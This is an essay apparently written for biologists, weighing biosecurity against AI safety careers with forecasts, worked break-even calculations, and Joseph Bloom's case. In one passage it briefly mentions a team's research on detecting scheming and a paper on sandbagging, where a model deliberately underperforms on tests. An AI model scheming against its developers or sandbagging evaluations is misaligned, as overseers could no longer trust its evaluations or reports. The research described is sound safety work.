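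Some AI safety employers recruit biologists for their knowledge of biology. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, says its chemical and biological team of around 20 people includes biologists, chemists, machine-learning engineers and government specialists. The team tests what AI models can do, works out how someone might misuse them and develops safeguards (*Expression of Interest*). In summer 2026 the institute advertised for a virologist to lead research on how well AI systems perform virology tasks (listed by Effective Altruism as *Research Scientist, Virologist, Chem-Bio*). It also advertised for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, and applications for both posts closed on 6 September.

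AI companies have similar jobs. In July, Anthropic (2026) advertised for biological scientists to design systems that detect harmful behaviour and prevent misuse by sophisticated attackers.

These posts give a biologist a way into AI safety without starting again, but they mostly address pandemics that people cause with AI's help. A biologist who wants to leave biosecurity because she fears an AI takeover would not be working on that danger. She could learn about AI in such a post and later move to work on control or alignment.

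### Joseph Bloom's decision

Joseph Bloom, whose doubts about extinction-level pathogens came up earlier, tried both fields before choosing. He double-majored in computational biology and statistics, and worked in a laboratory that used machine learning to design and study proteins. After graduating he was disenchanted with science, partly because the laboratory had lost its funding, and he began a business analytics degree, planning to earn money to donate. He then spent two years at a start-up in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, where he wrote software, developed algorithms and published a paper that tested the company's product.

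In 2022 Joseph Bloom read a very pessimistic essay about AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about its dangers. Bloom says in *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI Alignment over bio* that the essay shocked him out of assuming that cleverer people were solving the problem. He left his job a few months later with a grant for retraining.

He had two doubts about going straight into AI safety. He thought that only people as exceptional as Yudkowsky could contribute, and he suspected that his background gave him a comparative advantage in biology. To settle both, he set up a project board and divided his time among three activities:

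- He read forum posts and spoke to people in both fields, including many of the specialists in the effective altruism community and a few outside it.
- He tested his ability. For AI he took courses in safety and deep learning and worked through programming tutorials. For biosecurity he found it harder to know what to do, so he took a few online courses and read papers.
- He wrote out how a very bad pandemic might happen, listed the points on which his conclusion depended and argued against different positions, including his own.

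After two to three months he was mostly convinced that he should work on AI safety. He had concluded that people could contribute to the field in many ways, including governance and machine-learning engineering, so he no longer thought he needed exceptional talent. He also judged that extinction from a biological catastrophe was much less likely than extinction from AI.

Bloom thinks biosecurity could be the more reasonable choice for someone who doesn't prioritize the long-term future, or who has a "much much stronger comparative advantage in biology". He also sees value in research by anyone with a good chance of finding out whether biological extinction risks are real. But he expects it to be "exceptionally rare" for a person to reduce existential risk more through biosecurity than through AI safety.

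Joseph Bloom has since maintained or written two software packages that researchers use to study the inside of language models, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme he attended. He also co-founded Decode Research, which builds tools for AI safety researchers. He now runs the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, which was also recruiting virologists. According to his forum page, the team is concerned with monitoring and auditing AI systems and with detecting or preventing scheming, in which a system secretly works against its developers. One of the team's papers, from December 2025, is about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

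His later success shows that he was right to think he could contribute to AI safety, but not that he would have achieved less in biosecurity. He had also already spent years programming and working with data, which made the move unusually easy. A virologist who followed the same process could reasonably choose biosecurity.

Bloom's trial of the two fields was also uneven, because AI safety had ready-made courses with exercises, while in biosecurity he could do little except read. Better teaching materials can easily make a person feel better suited to a field. Bloom doesn't say that this influenced him, and his view of the probabilities would probably have led him to AI anyway, but someone who thinks the two risks are closer in probability has more reason to worry about it.

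### "Longtermists Should Work on AI"

Bloom says the forum post *Longtermists Should Work on AI* (simeon_c and Amber Dawn, 2022) was particularly influential at the time. It argues that almost everyone who thinks most moral value lies in the future should work on AI if they want to do as much good as possible. Its claim that this includes most people with a biology background started the forum dispute mentioned earlier.

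The post argues that a superintelligent AI system could kill everyone, or it could make humanity far richer and help it spread through the universe, so the technology is unlikely to have a neutral effect on the long-term future. It claims that no other known danger has comparable stakes. It also says that Ord greatly overestimates biological risk, because about 1,000 survivors might be enough for humanity to recover and better genetic sequencing should catch viruses that spread without symptoms.

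According to the post, some people are a poor fit for AI, but this is likely to be rare because the field needs community organisers, writers, project managers, fundraisers and people with political influence. It also suggests that biology could be useful, since studying how evolution shapes organisms might help researchers predict what AI training will produce. When a commenter asked what share of longtermists should work on AI, simeon_c answered at least 95%, and probably nearer 99%, if people had no personal preferences.

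Several replies accept that AI matters most but consider the post's conclusion too confident. Gideon Futerman objected that the post considers only importance. If AI were 100 times as likely as biology to cause a catastrophe but 10,000 times as hard to make progress on, biology would be the better choice. Thomas Kwa answered that differences in tractability are rarely that large. Kwa is probably right about the extreme case, but at the midpoints of Cotra's ranges, biosecurity needs to be only about 2.4 times as tractable as AI safety to be the better choice.

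Another commenter, Arepo, argued that a collapse from which humanity has a 90% chance of recovering is still a tenth as bad as extinction. simeon_c replied that, even on this assumption, biological disasters would need more than a 5% chance of causing a collapse this century to overturn the 95% figure. The 2022 tournament gives simeon_c some support, since its biorisk experts gave the engineered catastrophe a 3% chance and a collapse of civilisation is presumably less likely.

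MathiasKB thought the post relied far too heavily on untestable abstract reasoning, and noted that people who had spent decades on the subject were less confident. simeon_c answered that people can still estimate expected value under uncertainty. That is true, but the uncertainty makes an estimate of 95% to 99% hard to defend. David Mears pointed out that timing could also reverse the conclusion. If biology had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each century, and AI had a 5% chance this century and 10% in later ones, people working now should choose biology, other things being equal.

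The logarithmic rule provides a check on the 95% figure. If the two problems are equally tractable, the best ratio of AI safety workers to biosecurity workers equals the break-even ratio. Ord's estimates give a corrected ratio of 3.2, which puts 76% of workers in AI safety and 24% in biosecurity. The midpoints of Cotra's ranges give a ratio of 16.3, which puts 94% in AI safety. The claim that 95% of longtermists should work on AI is therefore reasonable on Cotra's numbers but too high on Ord's. By the headcounts given earlier, about 87% of the people in the two fields already work on AI.

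But the claim about biologists doesn't follow from the claim about longtermists. If 6% of the workforce belongs in biosecurity, that 6% should be the people who give up the least by working there, and many of them will be biologists. Suppose 10% of the workforce has a biology background, and half of the biosecurity posts need engineers, founders or other non-biologists. Biologists would then fill posts equal to 3% of the workforce, so about 30% of them should stay in biosecurity. If biologists made up only 3% of the workforce, all of them should stay. simeon_c and Amber Dawn would need to show that biologists are so common, or of so little use to biosecurity, that most of them would be better employed elsewhere.

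The long list of possible jobs has a similar weakness. Stefan Schubert remarked in the comments that community building or designing websites can help with AI risk but isn't especially related to AI, and simeon_c agreed. Most of these jobs aren't especially related to biology either, so a biologist's years in a laboratory would count for little. The list shows that she could find some role, so her f_AI isn't zero, but not that she would be better than the other applicants.

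Raphaël S, another commenter, thought AI safety had plenty of people who wanted to join but too few jobs for them, so people working on other problems should generally stay where they were. simeon_c thought the community would find more projects if it took AI more seriously. Funding has since grown enormously, which supports simeon_c's view, but a biologist still can't infer from it how many people would compete with her for a particular post.

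### How long training takes

The table compares three routes into each field. The assumed preparation times are five years for a PhD, one year for a fellowship route that includes courses and a job search, and three months for a direct move into a job the biologist can already do. The columns cover roughly the range of forecasts for when advanced AI will arrive, counting from late 2026.

| Route | Useful years if AI arrives in 2 years | In 6 years | In 24 years |
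|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Fellowship | 1 | 5 | 23 |
| Direct move | 1.75 | 5.75 | 23.75 |

If advanced AI arrives in six years, the PhD makes sense for a biologist only if it would make her more than five times as productive as the fellowship would. If AI arrives in 24 years, the PhD has to make her only about 21% more productive. If she gives each date a 50% chance, she should expect 10 useful years after a PhD and 14 after a fellowship, so the PhD has to make her at least 40% more productive.

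This somewhat understates the PhD's value, because a student can do useful work before graduating. If she spent a quarter of her time on research that directly reduced the risk, the required improvement on the six-year timeline would fall from a factor of 5 to about 2.2. A thesis on air disinfection or testing AI models might easily meet that condition, while one on an unrelated protein would not.

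Some biosecurity jobs require a PhD, but the field is young enough for people to contribute without one. Neither Cassidy Nelson nor Georgia Ray had a PhD when they did research that fed into the Apollo Program for Biodefense, a set of recommendations that 80,000 Hours says helped influence the Biden administration. 80,000 Hours suggests that people ask whether they could get into a leading PhD programme, but as a sign of research ability rather than a requirement.

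Fellowships are much shorter. The main research phase at MATS lasted ten weeks in the summer of 2024, so most of the year in the table goes on preparation, applications and finding a job afterwards. A year could be too short for a biologist who has never programmed, and longer than someone like Bloom would need.

A biologist who has already finished her PhD is choosing between moving directly within biosecurity and spending a year retraining for AI safety. If she retrains, she would lose 43% of her useful years if AI arrives in two years, 13% if it arrives in six and 3% if it arrives in 24. Short timelines make AI the more urgent problem, but they also leave her less time to become good at working on it. The AI safety posts that use biology are most attractive when timelines are short, because she could start on them almost at once.

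The table counts only the years before advanced AI arrives, which would be right only if later work had no value. That may be nearly true of research on controlling the first such systems, but it is less true of biosecurity because the danger from pathogens could last for years after AI first raises it.

### Switching costs and motivation

For a biologist who moves into AI safety, losing seniority can be a bigger drawback than losing time. A postdoctoral researcher who has spent six years on influenza has contacts, a reputation and good judgement about which projects will fail. In AI safety she might have to compete with 23-year-olds who program better than she does. 80,000 Hours advises people later in their careers to look for ways to use the strengths they already have, and says that this seldom means retraining from scratch.

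The move doesn't have to be permanent. One member of the respirator project studied mechanical engineering, moved into AI safety and briefly ran METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, before working on protective equipment. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that some of the best people in biosecurity entered it through his programme's grants for people changing careers. Returning to academic biology would probably be harder, because a gap in publications counts against an applicant.

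Motivation affects f directly. If a biologist would work in biosecurity for ten years but lose motivation and leave AI safety after four, she would contribute 60% fewer years to AI safety, whatever her ability. 80,000 Hours notes that some people find it frustrating to work on a problem with few clear solutions, and biosecurity has more projects whose results they can see. Others would find it harder to spend years stockpiling equipment for a pandemic that may never come.

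simeon_c and Amber Dawn accept that people may have good personal reasons not to work on AI. They warn, though, against letting those reasons persuade someone that the job she prefers must also be the one that does the most good. A biologist can guard against this by writing down her estimate of R × f before she considers which job she would enjoy, and then adjusting it for how long she would realistically stay.

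### Cheap tests of fit

A biologist loses less by trying both fields than by choosing the wrong one. If advanced AI arrives in six years, three months of testing takes up about 4% of her useful years. If there is a 10% chance that she then moves to a field where she would do twice as much good, the expected gain is 10%. If advanced AI arrives in two years, the same test would take up about 14%, so a shorter test or one done in the evenings would be better.

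A biologist can start by asking people in both fields what they do all day, which takes little time and may quickly rule out a job. She might then take a part-time course, such as the one in biosecurity from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that 80,000 Hours recommends. Fellowships take longer but give her real work and a supervisor who can compare her with other people. Several now cover the overlap between AI and biology, including a biosecurity track at MATS, so she can test her fit for AI work without first giving up her expertise.

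To avoid the imbalance in Bloom's trial, she should do a similar piece of work in each field and have a specialist judge each one. For AI safety, she could repeat a small published experiment on a language model. For biosecurity, she could analyse a public set of wastewater sequences or write a short proposal for stockpiling masks in her own city. If she spends two weeks on each, she will learn more from the specialists' comments than from which subject felt easier.

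Job applications are the most realistic test because they compare her with the people she would compete against. If an employer makes her an offer, 80,000 Hours suggests asking how large an annual donation the organisation would accept instead of hiring her. An organisation that would need $300,000 a year to give her up values her much more than one that would accept $20,000. The answers are only rough, because employers may flatter a candidate they want and a rich organisation will name a higher figure than a poor one. One rejection is weak evidence, since that employer may have had an unusually strong applicant. If she applies for ten similar posts in each field and reaches the final round for six in biosecurity and none in AI safety, she has good evidence that biosecurity suits her better.

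## The comparison worked through with numbers

The four pairs of estimates in the table give break-even ratios from about 3 to 38. Ajeya Cotra's figures are the midpoints of her ranges, and Ord's come from *The Precipice*. The last two rows show the median forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and include engineered pathogens as the only biological risk. All four ratios include the correction for the other catastrophe.

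| Source | AI risk | Biological risk | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 25% | 2% | 16.3 |
| Ord | 10% | 3.3% | 3.2 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 |
| Tournament domain experts | 3% | 1% | 3.1 |

If a biologist could remove ten times as large a share of the biological risk as of the AI risk, she should choose biosecurity if she trusts Ord's or the domain experts' estimates, and AI safety if she trusts Cotra's or the superforecasters'.

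### Three invented biologists

The three people below are invented. The estimates of the fraction of risk each would remove start from the logarithmic rule and the headcounts of 1,100 in AI safety and 160 in biosecurity. If doubling either workforce removed 1% of the risk it works on, a typical newcomer would remove about 13 millionths of the AI risk or 90 millionths of the biological risk. A range of multipliers then adjusts these figures for each person's ability, the strength of the runner-up and the years she would lose to training. The multipliers are guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

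A senior virologist advises health ministers on laboratory safety. In biosecurity she is worth two to six typical newcomers, because few people have both her knowledge and her access. Some of that access would help her in AI policy, but she has never trained a model and would compete with people who have, so her multiplier there is 0.2 to 0.6.

A computational biologist programs every day and would be an ordinary hire in either field, so her multiplier is 0.5 to 1.5 in both. She could exceed this in biosecurity if she can found a project, because founders are scarce there. But the forum post *AIxBio looks pretty bad* recommends sending only the next three to five undecided people of this kind into biosecurity, so this advantage may not last long.

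A first-year PhD student works at the bench and can't program. If she stays in biology, she has years of training left and then faces strong competition for laboratory posts, so her multiplier is 0.1 to 0.5. If she leaves for AI safety, she needs at least a year of retraining, but more posts would be open to her, so her multiplier is 0.2 to 1.

| | f in biosecurity (millionths) | f in AI safety (millionths) | Ratio of the averages |
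|---|---|---|---|
| Senior virologist | 180–540, average 360 | 2.6–7.8, average 5.2 | 69 |
| Computational biologist | 45–135, average 90 | 6.5–19.5, average 13 | 6.9 |
| PhD student | 9–45, average 27 | 2.6–13, average 7.8 | 3.5 |

The averages treat the two ends of each range as equally likely. Comparing the last column with the four break-even ratios shows which career is better in each case, and the number in brackets is how many times better it is.

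| | Cotra | Ord | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior virologist | Biosecurity (4.2) | Biosecurity (21) | Biosecurity (1.8) | Biosecurity (23) |
| Computational biologist | AI safety (2.4) | Biosecurity (2.1) | AI safety (5.5) | Biosecurity (2.3) |
| PhD student | AI safety (4.7) | Biosecurity (1.07) | AI safety (11) | Biosecurity (1.1) |

The virologist should stay in biosecurity whichever pair she believes. Even if she is at the bottom of her range in biosecurity and the top of her range in AI safety, her ratio is 23, which is high enough to favor biosecurity under every pair except the superforecasters'. The better career for the computational biologist depends entirely on the pair. The student loses almost nothing by choosing AI safety if Ord or the domain experts are right, and gains a great deal if Cotra is right, so AI safety is the better choice for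 her unless she is nearly sure that Cotra is wrong.

### Which inputs reverse the answer

The two tables above give 12 answers, one for each combination of person and pair. The next table shows how many of the 12 reverse when one input at a time is set to a low or a high value. For the two risks, those values are the lowest and highest figures in the four pairs.

| Input | Low and high values | Answers reversed |
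|---|---|---|
| Biological risk | 0.01% and 3.3% | 9 |
| AI risk | 0.38% and 25% | 7 |
| Tractability of biosecurity relative to AI safety | One third and 3 | 6 |
| The person's f in biosecurity | Ends of her range | 3 |
| People working in biosecurity | 100 and 320 | 3 |
| The person's f in AI safety | Ends of her range | 2 |
| People working in AI safety | 1,100 and 2,000 | 0 |
| Correction for the other catastrophe | Without and with | 0 |

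The biological risk comes first mainly because the published estimates of it differ so much. Its lead over the AI risk would disappear if the AI range went up to Soares's 77% and the biological range went down to the 1 in 600,000 from the lowest exponent in the power-law table, because each risk would then reverse ten answers.

The table understates the importance of personal fit because it varies only one of the two fs at a time. A person may turn out to be better than expected in one field and worse in the other, which changes both. Moving both fs to opposite ends of their ranges reverses seven answers, as many as varying the AI risk does.

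The inputs worth investigating also differ from person to person. Changing either of the computational biologist's own values of f alone doesn't reverse any of her answers, so she should spend her time on the probabilities and on tractability. Small changes to the student's own f reverse her two results that narrowly favor biosecurity.

### Counting deaths instead of extinction

Extinction probabilities leave out disasters that kill a tenth of humanity and stop there, but the tournament's catastrophe forecasts, which Hadshar and Williams report, include them. With a world population of eight billion,

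expected deaths = 8 billion × [P(extinction) + 10% × (P(catastrophe) − P(extinction))]

The 10% is the smallest death toll that counts as a catastrophe, so these figures are minimums.

| | AI | Engineered pathogens | Natural pathogens | AI ÷ pathogens, by deaths | AI ÷ pathogens, by extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 44 million | 7 million | 8 million | 2.9 | 32 |
| Domain experts | 312 million | 96 million | 8 million | 3.0 | 3.0 |

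AI ranks first on both extinction risk and expected deaths. But the superforecasters' ratio of AI risk to pathogen risk drops from 32 for extinction to 2.9 for expected deaths, almost the same as the experts' ratio. (The extinction ratio was 38 before natural pathogens were included.) It drops because extinction accounts for about two-thirds of the superforecasters' expected deaths from AI, but only about 6% of those from pathogens. Since the two groups' ratios for expected deaths are so close, a biologist who wants to prevent deaths doesn't need to decide which group to trust.

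At ratios of 2.9 and 3.0, all three invented biologists should choose biosecurity, though the student's result is close. But their values of f in biosecurity are based on a field of 160 people working on the worst pandemics, and far more people already work on natural outbreaks. If a biologist's work would reduce deaths from engineered pathogens only, the ratios are 6.2 for the superforecasters and 3.3 for the experts. At the superforecasters' ratio, the student should then choose AI safety, and the computational biologist is close to a tie.

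Timing matters if only people now alive count, because many of them will have died of other causes by 2100. The same formula, applied to the superforecasters' figures, gives about 8 million expected deaths from AI before 2050. If the expected pandemic deaths based on their figures were spread evenly over the century, about 5.5 million would occur before 2050, and the ratio of AI deaths to pandemic deaths would be only 1.5.

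The AI forecasts may be too low, since they were made before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the Metaculus estimate of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% in about a year, and that the same proportional rise would take the superforecasters from about 2% to 5%. If all their AI figures rose in the same proportion, their ratio by deaths would be 7.3. But when the organisers asked a few participants in May 2023 whether they wanted to change their forecasts, most did not.

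### Preventing catastrophe for the sake of people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing such disasters doesn't depend on future generations. They think the usual argument, that losing future generations would be an overwhelming loss, implies that governments should impose extreme costs on people now for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions to build permanently sealed underground colonies. No democracy would accept that, so Shulman and Thornley use the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to road safety and pollution.

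They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics with a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war gives a risk of at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

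Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that they would lower the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation then runs as follows:

- The measures save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
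- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The measures therefore pass the test even if we count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, which would make the case much stronger.

The weak step is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it only by saying that the measures would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 worlds like ours. The measures break even if they reduce risk by about 0.06 points, or 3% of the decade's risk. If the risk were a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley assume, the measures would have to remove about a third of it to break even, which is much harder to believe.

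Their argument supports work on both AI and pandemics, but about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise goes to pandemic measures and $10 billion to AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures also pass the cost-benefit test without any forecast of unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost each year. A biologist who distrusts every extinction estimate therefore still has a reason to work on pandemics.

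The same approach works for a career. Based on the domain experts' forecasts, the computational biologist would save about 8,600 lives in expectation by working on engineered pathogens and about 4,100 by working on AI. Both figures depend on the assumption that doubling a workforce removes 1% of the risk, but either career could be worthwhile even without counting future people.

### Adding the good that AI could do

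Eli Lifland's objection to Cotra was that extinction probabilities leave out work on making a future with AI go well. A further term can represent this. Let u be the proportion by which an AI career improves the value of the future if humanity avoids both catastrophes. Biosecurity is then the better choice when

f_bio × (odds of biological catastrophe) > f_AI × (odds of AI catastrophe) + u

On Ord's figures, the computational biologist's left side is 3.1 millionths and her AI term is 1.4 millionths. She should switch to AI safety if u, the value of her work on good outcomes, is more than 1.7 millionths, which is slightly more than the value of her work against a takeover. The virologist's u would have to be about 20 times the value of her work against a takeover, while the student's u would only have to be 7% of the value of the student's work against a takeover.

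On the AI side, u should include only the improvement that the person's own work would make. The whole value of a good future with AI is already part of V for both careers, because a pandemic that ended humanity would destroy that future too. Cotra's reply to Lifland also applies here, because someone whose job is to detect deceptive models may contribute very little to how people use safe ones.

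The term can be negative. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* describes an argument for building aligned superintelligence quickly, because every year of waiting exposes humanity to extinction from other causes. If that is right, when safety work delays a beneficial system, the extinction risk added by the delay should be subtracted from the work's value.

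### Why averages mislead

The ratios in the four-pair table differ by a factor of 12. If the computational biologist doesn't know which pair to trust, she can average the risk reductions, with equal weight on the four pairs. The combined break-even ratio is then 6.8, almost exactly her own ratio of 6.9. Averaging the ratios themselves gives about 15, which would favor AI safety, but this is as misleading here as it was for f.

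Leaving out the superforecasters' ratio of 38 changes the combined ratio by less than 0.1, because if the superforecasters are right, both risks are so small that neither career achieves much. The pairs with the largest probabilities, Cotra's and Ord's, determine the result.

A similar problem arises within each career. Suppose R_bio is equally likely to be 0.03%, 0.3% or 3%, and f is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100 millionths. Multiplying the middle values gives a risk reduction of 0.03 millionths. The averages are 1.11% and 37 millionths, and multiplying those gives 0.41 millionths, almost 14 times as much. The higher figure is the correct expected value if R and f are independent, but 81% of it comes from the one case in nine where both are at their highest. In each of the other eight cases, the career reduces risk by less than the expected value.

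Using the averages of R and f also gives the wrong answer when the two are linked, as in the earlier example about AI risk. Here the expected reduction is 0.03 millionths if a high risk always goes with a low f, and 1.01 millionths if it always goes with a high f. A biologist should therefore write down a few scenarios, each with its own R and f, calculate the reduction in each, and average the results.

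### High background risk

*Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord, 2014) began a line of work which concludes that reducing the danger to humanity is not necessarily more valuable when the danger is greater. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Adamczewski, 2017) and *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad) developed the approach further.

In the simplest version, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing has value after extinction. Preventing extinction this century then saves, on average,

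v / r

If a century is worth v and the extinction risk per century is r, the expected value of the future is v / r. At a risk of 20%, that is five centuries' worth of value, because humanity would probably die out soon anyway. At 1%, it is 100 centuries' worth. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 5% of a century at 20% risk and a whole century at 1%. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × r × v / r, or f × v, whatever the level of risk, so even removing all of it would add only one century's worth of value.

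A biologist who thinks humanity is in great danger can't assume that her work has astronomical value. A *Summary* of Thorstad's work on the mathematics of existential risk notes that he criticises Millett and Snyder-Beattie's cost-effectiveness model for ignoring background risk. If the risk from other sources is high, this omission makes their biosecurity programme look more cost-effective than it is.

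If only extinction counts, a higher background risk reduces the value of both careers by the same factor, so the break-even ratio stays the same. But it also makes extinction less important relative to disasters that people survive. Suppose a catastrophe that kills 10% of people destroys a tenth of a century's value. When both kinds of disaster count, the superforecasters' ratio is about 28 if the background risk is 1% per century and about 9 if it is 20%. A higher background risk therefore strengthens the case for biosecurity for someone who uses their forecasts.

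How long the benefits last can also change the comparison. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to actions with different lifespans, from a law on AI computing power that the next government repeals after five years to an asteroid shield that works for thousands of years. If an action lowers a risk by the same fraction in every future century, it is worth about 1/r times as much as one that works for a single century, where r is the risk per century. At a risk of 20%, it is worth about five times as much. Clean-air standards in buildings and a reliable method of aligning AI might last that long, but a safeguard designed for one generation of AI models would not.

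The pessimistic conclusion depends on the risk staying high. Many people who worry about extinction think that this is an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will soon fall, which Thorstad doubts. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that doubt is not enough, because his result holds only if the chance of ever reaching a very low risk is close to zero. For example, if there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01%, preventing extinction now saves about 1,000 centuries on average, compared with five if the risk is certain to stay at 20%. The reply is persuasive for anyone who accepts expected value, though it relies on a small probability of an enormous benefit, and some people distrust that kind of reasoning.

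### Wanting to make a difference

Some people are reluctant to choose a career that might do no tangible good or might cause harm, even if its expected value is high. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* calls this difference-making risk aversion. It distinguishes this from wanting to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, and from ambiguity aversion, which is caution about actions whose probabilities are very uncertain.

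The standard way to model the attitude is to compare each option with a default, such as doing nothing, and give large differences less than proportional weight. Suppose an AI project has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a biosecurity project has a 20% chance of doing 40. The AI project has the higher expected value, at 10 units compared with 8. To make each extra unit count for less than the one before, we can take the square root of the good done before multiplying by the probability. The AI project then scores 0.32 and the biosecurity project 1.26, about four times as much. Ambiguity aversion also favors biosecurity, because people can test a respirator more reliably than an alignment method.

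A strong dislike of making no difference supports biosecurity less than it seems to if the aim is only to prevent extinction. The virologist's chance of making the decisive difference is at most a few in 100,000 in either field, so someone with this attitude should avoid both. The attitude does favour biosecurity work that is also useful in ordinary outbreaks, such as developing better masks for hospitals.

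In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), Greaves, Thomas and colleagues object that a benevolent person wants the world to be better, which is not the same as wanting to be the one who improves it. They show that this kind of risk aversion can lead a group to defeat its own aims. Suppose 10,000 biologists can each either save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 200. If each chooses the certain option to be sure of making a difference, they save 10,000 lives. If they all take the gamble and their results are independent, they almost certainly save between 14,000 and 26,000.

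The attitude can also lead someone to reject an option that is better by any impartial standard. *Better difference-making views* (St Jules, 2024) describes two actions that each have a 50% chance of leading to a tornado, but in different circumstances. The prospects for the world are identical, but a person with this attitude prefers whichever action is their default, even if the alternative is slightly better, because they give the possible harm from switching more weight than the equal possible benefit. Almost every action has unpredictable side effects of this kind, so the attitude can favour doing nothing or keeping to an existing plan. A biologist with this attitude whose default is to stay in biology would be biased against AI safety before looking at any evidence.

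St Jules has some sympathy for the attitude and suggests ways to repair it. One is to discount large benefits and large harms equally, which removes the bias towards inaction but still gives less weight to long shots. Another is to treat every option as the default in turn, which can make risky options look even better than they do under plain expected value. The two repairs therefore lead to different conclusions about whether to favour safer work. A biologist who simply dislikes the idea of wasting her career should probably count that as part of her motivation and include it in f.

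### When another month of research is worth it

More research is valuable only if it might change the decision. The computational biologist has the most to gain from it, because the two careers come out almost equal for her when she gives the four pairs equal weight. The table shows, in millionths, how much each career would raise the chance of avoiding both catastrophes.

| If this pair is right | Biosecurity | AI safety |
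|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1.35 | 3.19 |
| Ord | 2.70 | 1.26 |
| Superforecasters | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Domain experts | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| **Average** | **1.23** | **1.22** |

If she could find out which pair was right, she would always choose the better career and achieve 1.70 millionths on average. That is 0.47 millionths, or 38%, more than she would achieve without knowing. If she has six useful years before advanced AI arrives, a month of research takes up 1/72 of that time, in which she would otherwise achieve 0.017 millionths. The month is worthwhile if it has more than about a 4% chance of settling the question. With only two useful years, the threshold is 11%.

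Even 4% may be optimistic. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament's four months of discussion did not materially change either the specialists' or the superforecasters' views. An undecided biologist is probably easier to persuade than people who have already committed to a number, and she can ask specialists about evidence that the tournament excluded. She should stop after a month if her estimates have barely moved.

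The same research would be worthless to the virologist, who would choose biosecurity under all four pairs. The student would gain only about 3% from learning which pair was right, so a month on that question is worthwhile only if it has nearly a 50% chance of answering it. She would gain about 13% from learning where she falls in her own two ranges, so a month on that needs only an 11% chance of success. She should therefore spend the month learning to program and asking an AI safety researcher to judge the result.
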